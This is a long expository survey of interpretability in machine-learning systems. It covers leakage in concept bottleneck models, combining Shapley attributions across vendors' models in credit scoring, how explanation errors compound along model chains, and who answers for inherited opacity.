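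Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. Makonnen and colleagues cite evidence that they do, though less than probabilities, while Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction. They disagree partly because Parisini and colleagues call a model "hard" only if it is trained independently. In joint training, an encoder for the concept "stripes" could output 1 for tigers and 0 for zebras. This hard score would carry a full bit about the answer, although it would be wrong about every zebra. An independently trained head is trained only on the true concepts, so it can't learn to exploit such errors.

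Sequential training can allow leakage. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* calls it a "zero-leakage protocol" because errors in the answer never influence the encoder, but the head still learns from the encoder's scores and can use any extra information in them. According to Parisini and colleagues, sequential models leak about as much as joint ones.

**Information limits.** Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but never requires it to exclude anything else. They add a penalty that pushes

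$$I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$$

toward zero, where *Z*ⱼ is the score for concept *j* and *X* is the picture. Once someone knows the true concept, in other words, the picture should tell them nothing more about the score. In practice, the penalty pulls the score toward 3 whenever the concept is present and toward −3 whenever it is absent. Tigers and zebras would end up with nearly the same score for stripes.

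To check the result, the team measured how much the scores revealed about relevant properties that were not among the concepts. In MPI3D, a dataset in which the task is to identify an object's shape, an ordinary model's scores removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about one such property, the object's horizontal position. The strongest penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower accuracy isn't a defect, because the model is relying less on undeclared information. This is reasonable for someone who wants an explanation, but explaining a model that is right only a quarter of the time may not be useful.

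Kalampalikis and colleagues let each answer depend only on the concepts an expert has linked to it, so the head can use the "tops" score for shirts but not for boots. These restrictions lowered accuracy on the clothing pictures to about 57%, below the 60% limit. They then added a separate channel of unnamed information, which raised accuracy to 92.4%. The concept scores no longer carry hidden extra information, but nobody can say what the channel contains. They switched the whole channel off at random during training to keep the head from relying on it too much. They also measured what share of the model's predictive power came from the named concepts.

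### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. People can rarely list every concept a task requires, and labelling them all would be too expensive. If the list is incomplete, the picture contains information about the answer that the concepts lack, so *I*(*Y*;*X* | *C*) is greater than zero. A model without leakage cannot use this information. Since few people will use a much less accurate model, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that researchers should control leakage instead of eliminating it.

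Leakage is benign, on this account, if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part for the concept, *C̄*ᵢ, and a remainder, *R*ᵢ. The remainders together must contain what the concepts leave out:

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

The information about each concept must also stay in its own part, so that a user can change the concept without disturbing anything else:

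$$I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The subscript −*i* means all the concepts except *i*. In the tiger example, a benign model would use a stripes score, which is 1 for every animal, and an unnamed number that separates tigers from zebras. Overwriting the stripes score would not change the unnamed number.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for mistakes the model makes after someone has replaced all its concept scores with the true values. The main demonstration uses CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model has those 22 concept scores plus 500 unnamed numbers, while the comparison model is trained independently and has only the 22 scores.

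| | Leaky model with the penalty | Model without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept quality (AUC; 50% is chance) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The leaky model also responded better to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the leaky model and in the model without leakage. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, compared with 4.45 between two training runs of the model without leakage. Without the penalty, only 2.01 of the leaky model's five matched. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the model without leakage does, and argues that claims about lost interpretability are unfalsifiable until critics say what they would measure, and that even a partial explanation is useful.

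This is strong evidence against the view that leakage always makes corrections unreliable. The evidence about explanations is weaker. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much the other inputs contribute, and 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The extra 25.7 points of accuracy must come mostly from information outside the 22 concepts. The paper argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. Such a model can't explain why a bird belongs to a species, but if its concepts are hard, a reader can use the named concepts to reproduce every decision it makes, right or wrong, which nobody can do for the leaky model.

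Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections if their concepts are incomplete. Leakage may also make models less reliable when conditions change, and may help them learn shortcuts that are unfair or violate privacy. The paper calls these concerns legitimate but does not try to answer them, arguing that shortcuts affect neural networks in general. It also does not optimise the second condition directly. It hypothesises that training tends to satisfy this condition because neural networks are biased towards simple solutions.

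The paper says its argument applies most strongly to label-free models, because their lists of concepts are always incomplete. But correcting the concepts in Park's label-free model made it worse, so that model, at least as trained, doesn't support the claim. It leaks, but not in the benign way described in the defence. It would take an experiment to find out whether the new penalty would fix it.

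The defence is convincing to someone who mainly wants to correct a model's mistakes, but a patient who asks why a model recommended a treatment has more reason to care that the deciding factor may be in an unnamed number.

### Looking inside a pretrained embedding

A pretrained embedding has no named parts. To find out what it contains, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a known property from the embedding. If a probe can tell from a text's embedding whether the text is about health, the embedding contains that information. The yes/no text embeddings of Oda and colleagues work this way, with probes that predict a language model's answers.

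A successful probe doesn't show that the downstream model uses the information the probe detects. Almudévar and colleagues trained classifiers to detect properties irrelevant to the task. The scores of an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about an object's vertical position in the MPI3D dataset and 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation in Shapes3D.

The result also depends on the probe. Parisini and colleagues examined an older leakage score based on small neural networks used to predict one concept from the representation of another. The score indicated leakage in hard models that should have had none, and it varied so much between repeated runs on the same model that it often couldn't separate leaky models from clean ones. Makonnen and colleagues found that their estimates depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible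 for a true amount of information. A probe can also test only for properties that somebody has thought of and can label.

A sparse dictionary doesn't require a list of properties in advance. A training procedure, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions *d*ₖ and rewrites each embedding *z* as a sum of a few of them plus a remainder:

$$z = \sum_k a_k d_k + r$$

The number *a*ₖ measures how strongly direction *k* is present. People or another language model then name each direction after looking at the examples in which it is strongest. The aim is for each direction to respond to a single concept. Espinosa Zarlenga compares this to the requirement that information about a concept stay in its own part. Researchers have also used such directions to change a language model's behaviour in targeted ways, so some directions affect the behaviour as well as describe it.

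If the downstream model reads the original embedding, it also receives *r*, which has no names to explain it. Passing on only the *a*ₖ would avoid this, but these are continuous numbers, so they can leak information beyond their names in the same way as concept scores. For example, a direction called "stripes" could have a strength of 0.9 for tigers and 0.8 for zebras, which could let the model tell the two apart. Someone who looked only at the direction's strongest examples would see tigers and think the name was right.

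The same problem can arise when a language model supplies the values directly. Suppose a lender asks a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how clearly each application letter describes a steady income, and uses the rating in a scorecard. The rating might also reflect how well the applicant writes. To find out, the lender could have people rate a sample of letters for steady income alone, then check whether the model's ratings predict default better than theirs. If they do, the model's ratings may reflect something besides income, or the model may be better at judging income. To tell which, the lender could rewrite some letters in better or worse prose, keeping the facts about income the same, and see whether the ratings change.

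## Explaining one decision across models with different owners

A lender that buys a credit score usually can't alter an applicant's records and rerun the vendor's model to see what changes, but it can ask the vendor to help explain the decision. Researchers have worked out how several companies could explain one decision together while each keeps its model secret, and have studied how errors build up in these joint explanations.

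### Dividing a decision among its inputs

An attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, giving each input a positive share if it raised the output and a negative share if it lowered it. An input can only raise or lower the output relative to something, so an attribution needs a baseline, which is another set of input values to compare the applicant's with. On the credit scorecard, the applicant's ExternalRiskEstimate of 33 adds 1.799 points toward default. It accounts for 2.893 points when the baseline is a borrower with an estimate of 85, who gets −1.094 points, but only 0.782 when the baseline is a borrower with an estimate of 68, who gets 1.017 points, and both figures are correct.

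Chen and colleagues, who removed ExternalRiskEstimate from the FICO data, give another example from a model that predicts death within 15 years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and gender received large shares. When they compared him with other older men, gender no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. They recommend averaging the shares over many baselines, because a single baseline can introduce bias. For example, if the baseline is an all-black image, the black pixels in a picture of a black horse get almost no credit.

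Their method approximates the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. Start with the baseline's values and switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each switch. The changes can depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. The shares then satisfy a condition called efficiency:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x^e) - f(x^b)$$

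Here *x*ᵉ is the applicant, *x*ᵇ is the baseline and *φ*ⱼ is the share of input *j*. The shares sum to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's.

Twenty-two inputs give about 4.2 million combinations of switched and unswitched values. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so no known method stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows. Fast exact methods do exist for linear models and decision trees.

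Even for a fixed model and applicant, Shapley values aren't unique. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several versions that treat the model and its data differently. Some spread credit among correlated inputs, so an input can get credit even if the model never uses it. Chen and colleagues chose a version that switches each input independently of the others. This version credits only the inputs the model uses, but it can test the model on unrealistic combinations of values. Two companies that want to combine their attributions would have to agree on a version.

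### Passing a share back to the vendor

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 8 more points of risk than a baseline borrower. The bank attributes 5 of them to high card balances and 3 to a credit score it bought. On this score, where higher means riskier, the applicant has 0.7 and the baseline borrower 0.4, a difference of 0.3. If the bank stops there, the applicant learns little from hearing that a credit score added 3 points.

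Chen and colleagues call their method G-DeepSHAP. It continues the explanation inside the vendor's company:

1. The bank tells the vendor that the score received 3 points.
2. The vendor explains its own score against the same baseline borrower. It finds that recent late payments raised the score by 0.4 and a long credit history lowered it by 0.1.
3. The vendor divides the 3 points by 0.3, which makes 10 points for each unit of the score.
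4. It multiplies its own shares by 10 and returns the results to the bank.

| Vendor's input | Effect on the score | Points in the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Recent late payments | +0.4 | +4 |
| Long credit history | −0.1 | −1 |
| Total | +0.3 | +3 |

The bank can now tell the applicant that card balances added 5 points, late payments added 4 and a long credit history took away 1. The total is still 8. For a single score *s*, the calculation, which the paper calls the generalized rescale rule, is

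$$\psi_j = \phi_j \times \frac{\psi_{\text{score}}}{s(x^e) - s(x^b)}$$

where *φ*ⱼ is the effect of input *j* on the score, *ψ*ₛcore is the share the bank gave the score, and *ψ*ⱼ is the input's final share. Because of efficiency, the *φ*ⱼ sum to the denominator, so the *ψ*ⱼ always sum to *ψ*ₛcore. If the vendor had bought one of its own inputs from a third company, it could pass that input's share further upstream in the same way without changing the total. Each company can use a different attribution method as long as the method is efficient.

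The rule could also help when a record affects a decision by two routes, as late payments probably do on the credit scorecard. If a bank's own model gave late payments 2 points directly and the vendor returned 4 more, the bank could report a total of 6. The two companies would first have to check that they mean the same thing by "late payment".

### The simulated lender

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the FICO home equity data, splitting the 22 remaining features among three imaginary companies. According to the preprint's appendix, a "fraud" model used three features about when the borrower had opened accounts, and a "credit" model used nine, mostly about late payments and the number of accounts. The bank's model used the other ten features and the fraud and credit scores. The fraud and bank models were boosted decision trees, and the credit model was a small neural network.

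On test data, the bank's model had an AUC of 0.681. This means it ranked a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one 68.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The team explained 1,000 applicants against 100 baseline borrowers and compared G-DeepSHAP with three methods that need access to all the models at once. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions near a case, while KernelSHAP and IME estimate Shapley values by sampling. To test the explanations, the team replaced the five features with the largest positive shares with baseline values and measured how far the prediction fell. They did the same for negative shares, where the prediction should rise. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best of the other methods and was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME. It was about ten times faster than LIME and much more accurate. But the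 test uses only the order of the features, so it doesn't show whether the number of points reported for each one is right.

In the bank's own explanation, the fraud and credit scores were among the most important inputs. G-DeepSHAP traced the fraud score mainly to the age of the borrower's oldest account, and an old account was a good sign. It traced the credit score mainly to the number of months since the last late payment.

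That second result is odd because a low number of months, which should mean a recent late payment, was a sign of good risk. The same was true of the number of months since the last credit inquiry, one of the bank's own features. The likely reason is that the FICO data use negative codes for special cases, such as a borrower who has never paid late, and a model can treat such a code as a very small number of months. If so, the attribution identified the right feature, but a reader who relied on the feature's name would draw the wrong conclusion.

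The experiment's "fraud" score was also mislabelled, because the researchers trained that model to predict loan risk, like the other two. G-DeepSHAP shows which features went into the score, but an applicant could not tell from the shares that the model wasn't trained to predict fraud.

### When the shares are wrong

The rescale rule assumes that each unit of change in the score was worth the same number of points. This is true if all the models are linear, and Chen and colleagues prove that the rule then gives exact Shapley values. Otherwise it is an approximation, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the bank adds 3 points if the score is at least 0.25 above the baseline, and nothing otherwise. Late payments alone raise the score by 0.4, which earns the 3 points. The long credit history alone lowers it by 0.1, which earns nothing. Together they raise it by 0.3, which still earns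 3 points. The credit history therefore makes no difference, whichever factor is added first, and the exact Shapley values are 3 for late payments and 0 for credit history. The rescale rule still gives +4 and −1.

Both answers sum to 3, so checking efficiency won't reveal the mistake. The rule also hides influences that cancel. If late payments raise the score by 0.4 and another input lowers it by 0.4, the score equals its baseline, and the rule gives both inputs a share of zero to avoid dividing by zero.

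Chen and colleagues say that their method may be better suited to debugging models and finding patterns worth investigating than to high-stakes decisions, for which they suggest exact methods or interpretable models. They add that neither alternative is feasible when several companies own the models and keep them secret, as with credit scores, so they still consider their method promising in such cases.

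The companies would also have to use the same baselines. The rule works on one baseline at a time, so with 100 baseline borrowers the bank would send 100 shares for each applicant and score, and the vendor would need records for the same 100 people. If the vendor used its own average customer instead, and the applicant's score was 0.5 above that customer's, the vendor's shares would sum to 5 instead of 3 at 10 points per unit, and the bank would notice. If the vendor scaled the shares down to sum to 3, the bank would not notice, even though half of the explanation compared the applicant with a different baseline.

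The vendor might not want to take part at all, because returning shares for thousands of applicants would gradually reveal how its score works.

### Checking the vendor's answer

The bank can easily check only the sum. A vendor that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could attribute their share to late payments, and the total would still be 3.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a model's owner could mislead people who receive its explanations. The owner could make predictions with one model and explain another, switch models for certain inputs, or change the model after an audit. Many explanation methods also have settings that the owner could choose to make discrimination look harmless. A customer could look for inconsistencies across many explanations, but rarely has more than one.

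Their solution uses two cryptographic tools. The owner first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each explanation, the owner provides a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient verify that the agreed method, LIME, was run correctly on the committed model and reveals nothing else about the weights. In tests on neural networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce on a server with 64 processors, and about 0.12 seconds to check. A second version of LIME starts from the nearest point it can find where the prediction changes, which should suit someone who wants to know what separates refusal from approval. Proofs for this version took nearly five minutes to produce.

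A vendor could give such proofs to a bank, but they wouldn't work with G-DeepSHAP as it stands, because LIME's numbers don't have to sum to the difference from a baseline. Somebody would need to build a similar proof for a method whose numbers do. Yadav and colleagues also point out that an owner can train a model to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased predictions. Every proof for that model would be valid, so preventing this would require another proof that covers the training. A valid proof also doesn't show that the late payment in the file ever happened.

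The vendor must also agree to run the procedure. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that cryptographic audits typically need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation.

### How errors multiply along a chain

A vendor can also be honest and still make mistakes, and these matter more if other companies build on its explanation. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with local linear explanations, which describe how a model's output responds to small changes in its inputs. For a model *g* at the input *z*, the explanation is the matrix *W* that minimises the average of

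$$\|g(z+\delta u) - g(z) - W^{\top}u\|^2$$

over random directions *u*, where *δ* sets the size of the neighbourhood. As *δ* shrinks, *W* approaches the model's ordinary slopes at *z*.

To explain a whole chain, each developer multiplies its own slopes by those from its parent, as in the chain rule of calculus. If one more late payment raises a credit score by 0.02, and each unit of the score adds 10 points of risk, then that payment adds 0.2 points of risk. Errors multiply too, so if the vendor and the bank both overestimate their slopes by 10%, the result is 0.022 × 11 = 0.242, which is 21% too high.

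Theorem 1 in the paper limits the error for a linear chain of *d* components. Let *e* be the average squared error in the explanation of the component furthest upstream, and *E* the average squared error in the final explanation. For very small neighbourhoods,

$$E \le C_3^{\,d-1}\, e + C_4 \sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1} C_3^{\,\tau-1}$$

The theorem assumes that the models are smooth near the applicant and that their slopes are bounded. The error in each component's explanation must be random and independent of everything upstream, with a mean of zero and the same variance *σ*² for every entry. These conditions fit sampling error, but not a vendor that always understates the effect of the same input.

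Hopkins and colleagues conclude that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. Whether the limit grows this way depends on *C*₃, which the proof gives as

$$C_3 = C_1 + \dim_2(\Delta)\,\sigma^2$$

*C*₁ is the upper limit on a component's squared slope, which measures how strongly the component can amplify changes in its inputs. dim₂(Δ) is the number of columns in the error matrix, one for each of the component's outputs. As the number of components increases, the limit grows exponentially if *C*₃ is above 1, grows by the same amount with each component if *C*₃ equals 1, and levels off if *C*₃ is below 1.

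The table shows the difference for components with one output, with *e*, *σ*² and *C*₄ all set to 0.01:

| Components in the chain | *C*₃ = 0.5 | *C*₃ = 1.01 | *C*₃ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.105 | 10.23 |

The middle column describes components that pass changes on at full strength (*C*₁ = 1) and whose owners estimate the slopes to within about 10%. The squared error grows exponentially, but the growth is almost linear over ten components. After five components, the squared error is 0.051, so the typical error is its square root, about 23%.

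The paper also says that the bound is tight, meaning that some chain reaches it. In its example, every component has the same slope and the explanation stays the same size throughout. With three or more components, both can be true only if *C*₁ is 1, because otherwise the explanation would grow or shrink along the chain. The example therefore confirms exponential growth for the kind of chain in the middle column, but doesn't show that errors reach the limits in the last column.

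A low *C*₃ keeps the absolute error small, but the relative error can still be large. Suppose each of five components halves any change in its input, giving it a slope of 1/2, and each owner's estimate of that slope is typically off by 0.1. *C*₃ is then only 0.26, but the typical error in the combined slope is about 47% of its true value of 1/32.

### Longer and wider chains in simulation

Hopkins and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data with 12 features, using small neural networks arranged in trees. Each network received the original features and the outputs of its parents. They varied the tree's depth and its width, meaning the number of parents each network had. For 100 inputs in each of 50 trials, they compared two explanations of the same output. One was calculated by LIME with access to the whole system, and the other combined separate explanations using the chain rule.

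As the trees became deeper or wider, the two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions. The squared difference between them also grew for the median input and the worst tenth of inputs. It seemed to shrink for the best tenth, but the numbers there were very small.

The team then measured how far an applicant would have to move in the direction each explanation suggested before the decision changed. Applicants consistently had to move farther when following the combined explanation, and the extra distance increased with depth and width. Geometry explains at least part of this. If a straight boundary separates refusals from approvals, the shortest route crosses it at a right angle. An applicant who moves in a direction whose cosine with that route is 0.8 has to go 1.25 times as far, and at 0.5, twice as far. A job applicant who follows the combined explanation could spend months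 improving the wrong qualifications.

These results are good evidence of a trend, but they don't show how large the problem would be for a real lender. The researchers say that their training conditions weren't necessarily realistic and that they could have used untrained networks, since only the explanations mattered. Each LIME explanation also used just 50 or 100 samples, although the researchers say hundreds or thousands can be necessary. More samples would reduce the random error in each component's explanation and in the whole-system explanation used as the standard.

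A downstream developer can avoid combining explanations if the vendor lets it query the upstream model freely, but the paper estimates that this could make the model several orders of magnitude more expensive to use. If free querying isn't possible, the authors recommend that policymakers who require explanations either keep chains short and narrow or demand more accurate explanations from each company as the chain grows. They think other information passed along a chain needs similar care. A second study in the same paper finds that upstream fairness choices limit what downstream developers can achieve.

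### Which explanation to give

The two papers seem to disagree about whether companies can explain a decision together because they measure different things. G-DeepSHAP keeps the total correct however long the chain is, while the theorem concerns the individual slopes, which can be wrong even when the total is right. The theorem also doesn't cover models that change in steps, such as the boosted trees in the lending test. On the credit scorecard, raising ExternalRiskEstimate from 33 to 34 changes nothing, so a local explanation with a small neighbourhood would give the feature no weight. Comparing the applicant with a borrower at 85 gives the feature 2.893 points.

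A bank with one cooperative vendor can reasonably use G-DeepSHAP to say which records behind the score mattered most. The exact points are less trustworthy, and they don't show what to change. In the example with the threshold, the shares were +4 and −1, but an applicant without the late payments would have 3 fewer points, and one without the long history would have the same number as before. To learn what would change the decision, an applicant needs someone to run the whole pipeline with different inputs. Neither paper tested separate companies with real secrets and reasons to mislead each other.

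In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues ask whether an explanation of a decision made by several AI systems should combine each system's explanation, or whether the last one's is enough. They doubt that either would be accurate, and report that few or no standards exist for explanations that cross company boundaries. This gap has legal consequences because an employer that owes a job applicant an explanation under the EU's AI Act depends on information from upstream providers, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026).

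*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) extends attribution from a model's direct inputs to the causes behind them. In a simulation of gene regulation, ordinary methods gave most of the credit to genes that were directly correlated with the outcome, while the new method correctly ranked those genes' upstream regulators highest. It also ran in minutes, while earlier causal methods took hours. But it requires a graph of what causes what, which a bank would rarely have for the records that go into a vendor's score.

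Other researchers assign credit to whole components. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the success of a team of language-model agents among its members, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies similar ideas from game theory to such teams. Shapley values average what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team, so two interchangeable agents each get half the credit for what they contribute. The first paper says that an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating another's work, but that is true only of what it adds once the other agent is present. Two credit scores that carry the same information would also split the attribution, and each would look half as important as it would alone.

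A bank that attributes a decision to whole components can learn which vendor's score affected it most, but not which records were responsible. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) argues that before comparing answers to a question like this, people should check whether the system contains the information needed to answer it and who has access to that information. In the lending example, the vendor has the information. If the vendor refuses to take part, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that the credit score added 3 points, but not why.

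## Opacity that was inherited and opacity that was created

Opacity is inherited if it came with a component that someone else made and the component's user cannot remove it alone. A bank whose vendor won't explain a credit score, for example, may feel that it has done nothing wrong. Opacity is created if it results from the builder's own design choices, as when a bank trains a large neural network for a task that a short rule list would have done as well. The same opacity can be created by one company and inherited by another. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, created the opacity of its score by keeping the calculation secret, and the banks that buy the score inherit it.

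The definition of inherited opacity has two conditions, one about who made the component and one about who can remove the opacity. A component can meet one condition without meeting the other. Suppose a lender downloads a free forty-line script that tidies addresses, and nobody there reads it. Somebody else made the script, but any programmer on the staff could explain it within an hour, so the lender alone is responsible for not understanding it. A bank can also lose the ability to explain something it built itself, if the people who wrote it have left and kept no notes.

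### Who could explain the component

Someone can remove the opacity by explaining the component, or the user can replace it with a readable one. Users can nearly always replace a component if they accept the drawbacks, so asking who could explain it is more informative.

A secret credit score is the clearest example of inherited opacity. The scoring company could end it at any time by publishing its formula, but the lender using the score cannot.

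An open-weight encoder, such as an embedding model that anyone can download, is harder to classify. Its opacity counts as inherited because the encoder came from outside and its user can't explain it. But the maker isn't withholding anything, and can't say what a given number in the encoder's output stands for either. If the user had trained the same encoder in-house, they would know more about the training data but wouldn't understand the numbers any better. Calling the opacity inherited is therefore misleading if it suggests that the maker has an explanation to pass on.

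Suppose a company sells a lender a fraud detector and then closes. While the company existed, it could have explained the detector. Now a liquidator may have the code, or it may be lost. If the lender has a working copy and the detector is a small decision tree, an engineer may be able to reconstruct its rules, but the reasons for its thresholds were probably lost with the training data. The lender could have prepared for this with an escrow contract, under which a third party keeps the code and releases it if the maker fails. If the lender never asked for one, it contributed to the opacity.

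The last case is a builder who picks an opaque vendor although a readable product of similar quality was on sale. The builder did not make the vendor's formula secret, but did choose to make the lending system depend on it. The opacity is therefore inherited in the component and created in the system. A builder who chose freely in the first year can also find it very expensive to switch by the fifth. Hopkins and colleagues, in their stakeholder study of AI supply chains, describe how a customer who wants to leave a provider may have to retrain models, rebuild engineering workflows and retrain staff.

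| Case | Who could explain the component | What its user could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Short free script that nobody has read | The user | Read it |
| Secret credit score | The supplier | Buy a readable score, if there is one |
| Opaque vendor chosen over a readable one | The supplier | Switch, at a cost that grows with time |
| Component whose maker has closed | Whoever holds the code and records, or nobody | Replace it |
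| Open-weight encoder | Nobody, except in part | Use named features and perhaps lose accuracy |

Asking the supplier is unlikely to help a user except in the cases of the secret score and the chosen vendor. The word "inherited" also covers the encoder, so it is a poor guide to what to do next.

### Climate models

All these cases rest on the assumption that the opacity is in one component. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that opacity in complex simulations may not be confined to one component. A global climate model joins modules for the atmosphere, the ocean, ice and land. These modules are nominally separate, but they exchange results continually while the model runs, and modellers adjust them until the whole model behaves well. Modelling groups also build on one another's code, so early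 choices become hard to undo even when nobody remembers the reasons for them.

Errors that cancel out can defeat attempts to trace a model's behaviour to its parts. Suppose a climate model's cloud module makes it 2 units too warm and its ocean module makes it 2 units too cold, so the model as a whole is exactly right. If a group then replaces the cloud module with a perfect one, the model becomes 2 units too cold, and the new module appears to be at fault. An accurate overall result is therefore not evidence that each module is accurate, and an error that appears after a replacement may come from a module that didn't change.

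Lenhard and Winsberg call this confirmation holism, meaning that evidence bears on the model as a whole rather than on its individual modules. They conclude that analytic understanding of such models is extremely difficult or even impossible, and they expect different models to keep producing different forecasts.

A recent case gives their view some support. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to *Fixing High-ECS Models*, several of the models used for the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave values outside the consensus range, and finding out why is difficult. However, O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that climate scientists do diagnose errors despite the complexity. O'Loughlin suggests that they have a working knowledge of their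 models that they can't fully put into words, and recommends that they state in advance which errors they expect and compile a repertoire of known ones. Their success is a good reason to doubt the word "impossible". But inherited and created opacity still can't be cleanly separated, because a group that borrows an ocean module and tunes its own atmosphere to suit it produces behaviour that can't be attributed to either part alone.

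If a vendor's credit score underrates young borrowers, a lender that fits its own model on top of that score may end up with weights that compensate. The errors then cancel until the vendor corrects its score, after which the lender's model overrates young borrowers.

### "We did not make it"

The defence that companies draw from inherited opacity has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We did not make the component.
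2. We cannot open it.
3. So we need not answer for it.

The first premise is usually true of the component but not of the system. The lender chose the score, decided how much it should count and set the cut-off for refusal, so the refusal an applicant complains about is the lender's own decision.

When a lender says it cannot open a component, it may mean that the vendor forbids inspection, that the lender has nobody qualified, or that no one could explain how the component works. The lender can usually still learn something about it. It can compare scores with what borrowers later did, resubmit the same test cases each month, put a duty to give reasons in the contract, or ask the vendor to pass an explanation down the chain, as some attribution methods allow. A lender that tried none of these has little basis for saying what it could not have learned.

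Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that people are responsible only for what they made and can inspect. In ordinary life, people are responsible for more than that. A landlord, for example, is responsible to the tenants for a broken boiler even if the landlord didn't build it and doesn't know how to repair it.

Regulators have rejected this kind of argument as well. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this and held that anyone who deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on regulatory responsibility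 for it. The case concerned a lack of understanding, regardless of who built the model, so it bears on the second premise more than the first.

The excuse is partly right, because nobody can give an explanation they don't have. But "answer for" also covers correcting a mistake, paying compensation and accepting blame, and a lender can reverse a wrong refusal without knowing how the score works. The lender may even be at fault for the missing explanation, because it bought a product it knew it could never explain.

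A more careful version of the excuse has some legal weight. Reed and colleagues note that responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions the owner took, so a lender could plead that it had no means of foreseeing the vendor's error. They also point out that a company that monitors its systems closely gathers evidence that it knew of a problem, while one that hardly looks can plausibly plead ignorance. If regulators accept that defence, they give companies a reason to monitor less.

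### How responsibility disperses

The excuse does the most damage when everyone in a chain uses it. The downstream company blames the upstream component, and the supplier replies that the component was fine until the customer integrated it badly. Hopkins and colleagues describe the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, where an injured person may go from one support desk to the next without finding anyone who can help. Suppliers with little competition can make this worse by offering non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility.

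Reed and colleagues explain the dispersal by what each company knows. The developer of a model knows its limitations and how it tends to fail, but not how customers will use it. An intermediary who adapts the model for a particular purpose is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The final user knows the purpose best but may never hear of failures that others found upstream. This happens because suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, or may not know that they created a risk. The risk may also come from a combination of components and appear only when the whole system is in use.

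That last reason makes it hardest to assign responsibility, because the suppliers could all be telling the truth. Climate modellers face the same problem, though here it also raises legal questions.

Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. In a supply chain, these may be split between companies. Reed and colleagues propose keeping the regulated user, such as a bank, primarily responsible, while giving developers and intermediaries duties in proportion to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, though extending duties upstream would not obviously benefit a supplier.

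Both papers argue from the structure of markets and law rather than from counts of complaints that produced no result, so they show how responsibility can disperse but not how often it does.

### Risk, remedy and blame

Whether opacity was inherited matters differently for the risk, the remedy and the blame.

If two lenders use the same encoder in the same way, their systems make the same mistakes about the same applicants, even if one lender trained the encoder and the other downloaded it. Origin by itself therefore makes no difference to the harm, but circumstances that often accompany a bought component do. The vendor may change it without notice, the lender may not know what data went into it, and many other lenders may be using it too.

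When lenders share a score, a good borrower is more likely to be rejected by all of them. Suppose a score wrongly rejects 5% of good borrowers. If three lenders use different scores with that error rate and unrelated errors, the chance that all three reject the same good borrower is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If they use the same score and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 20. Hopkins and colleagues list this sameness among the harms of AI supply chains, because a flaw in one popular model can spread to everything built on it.

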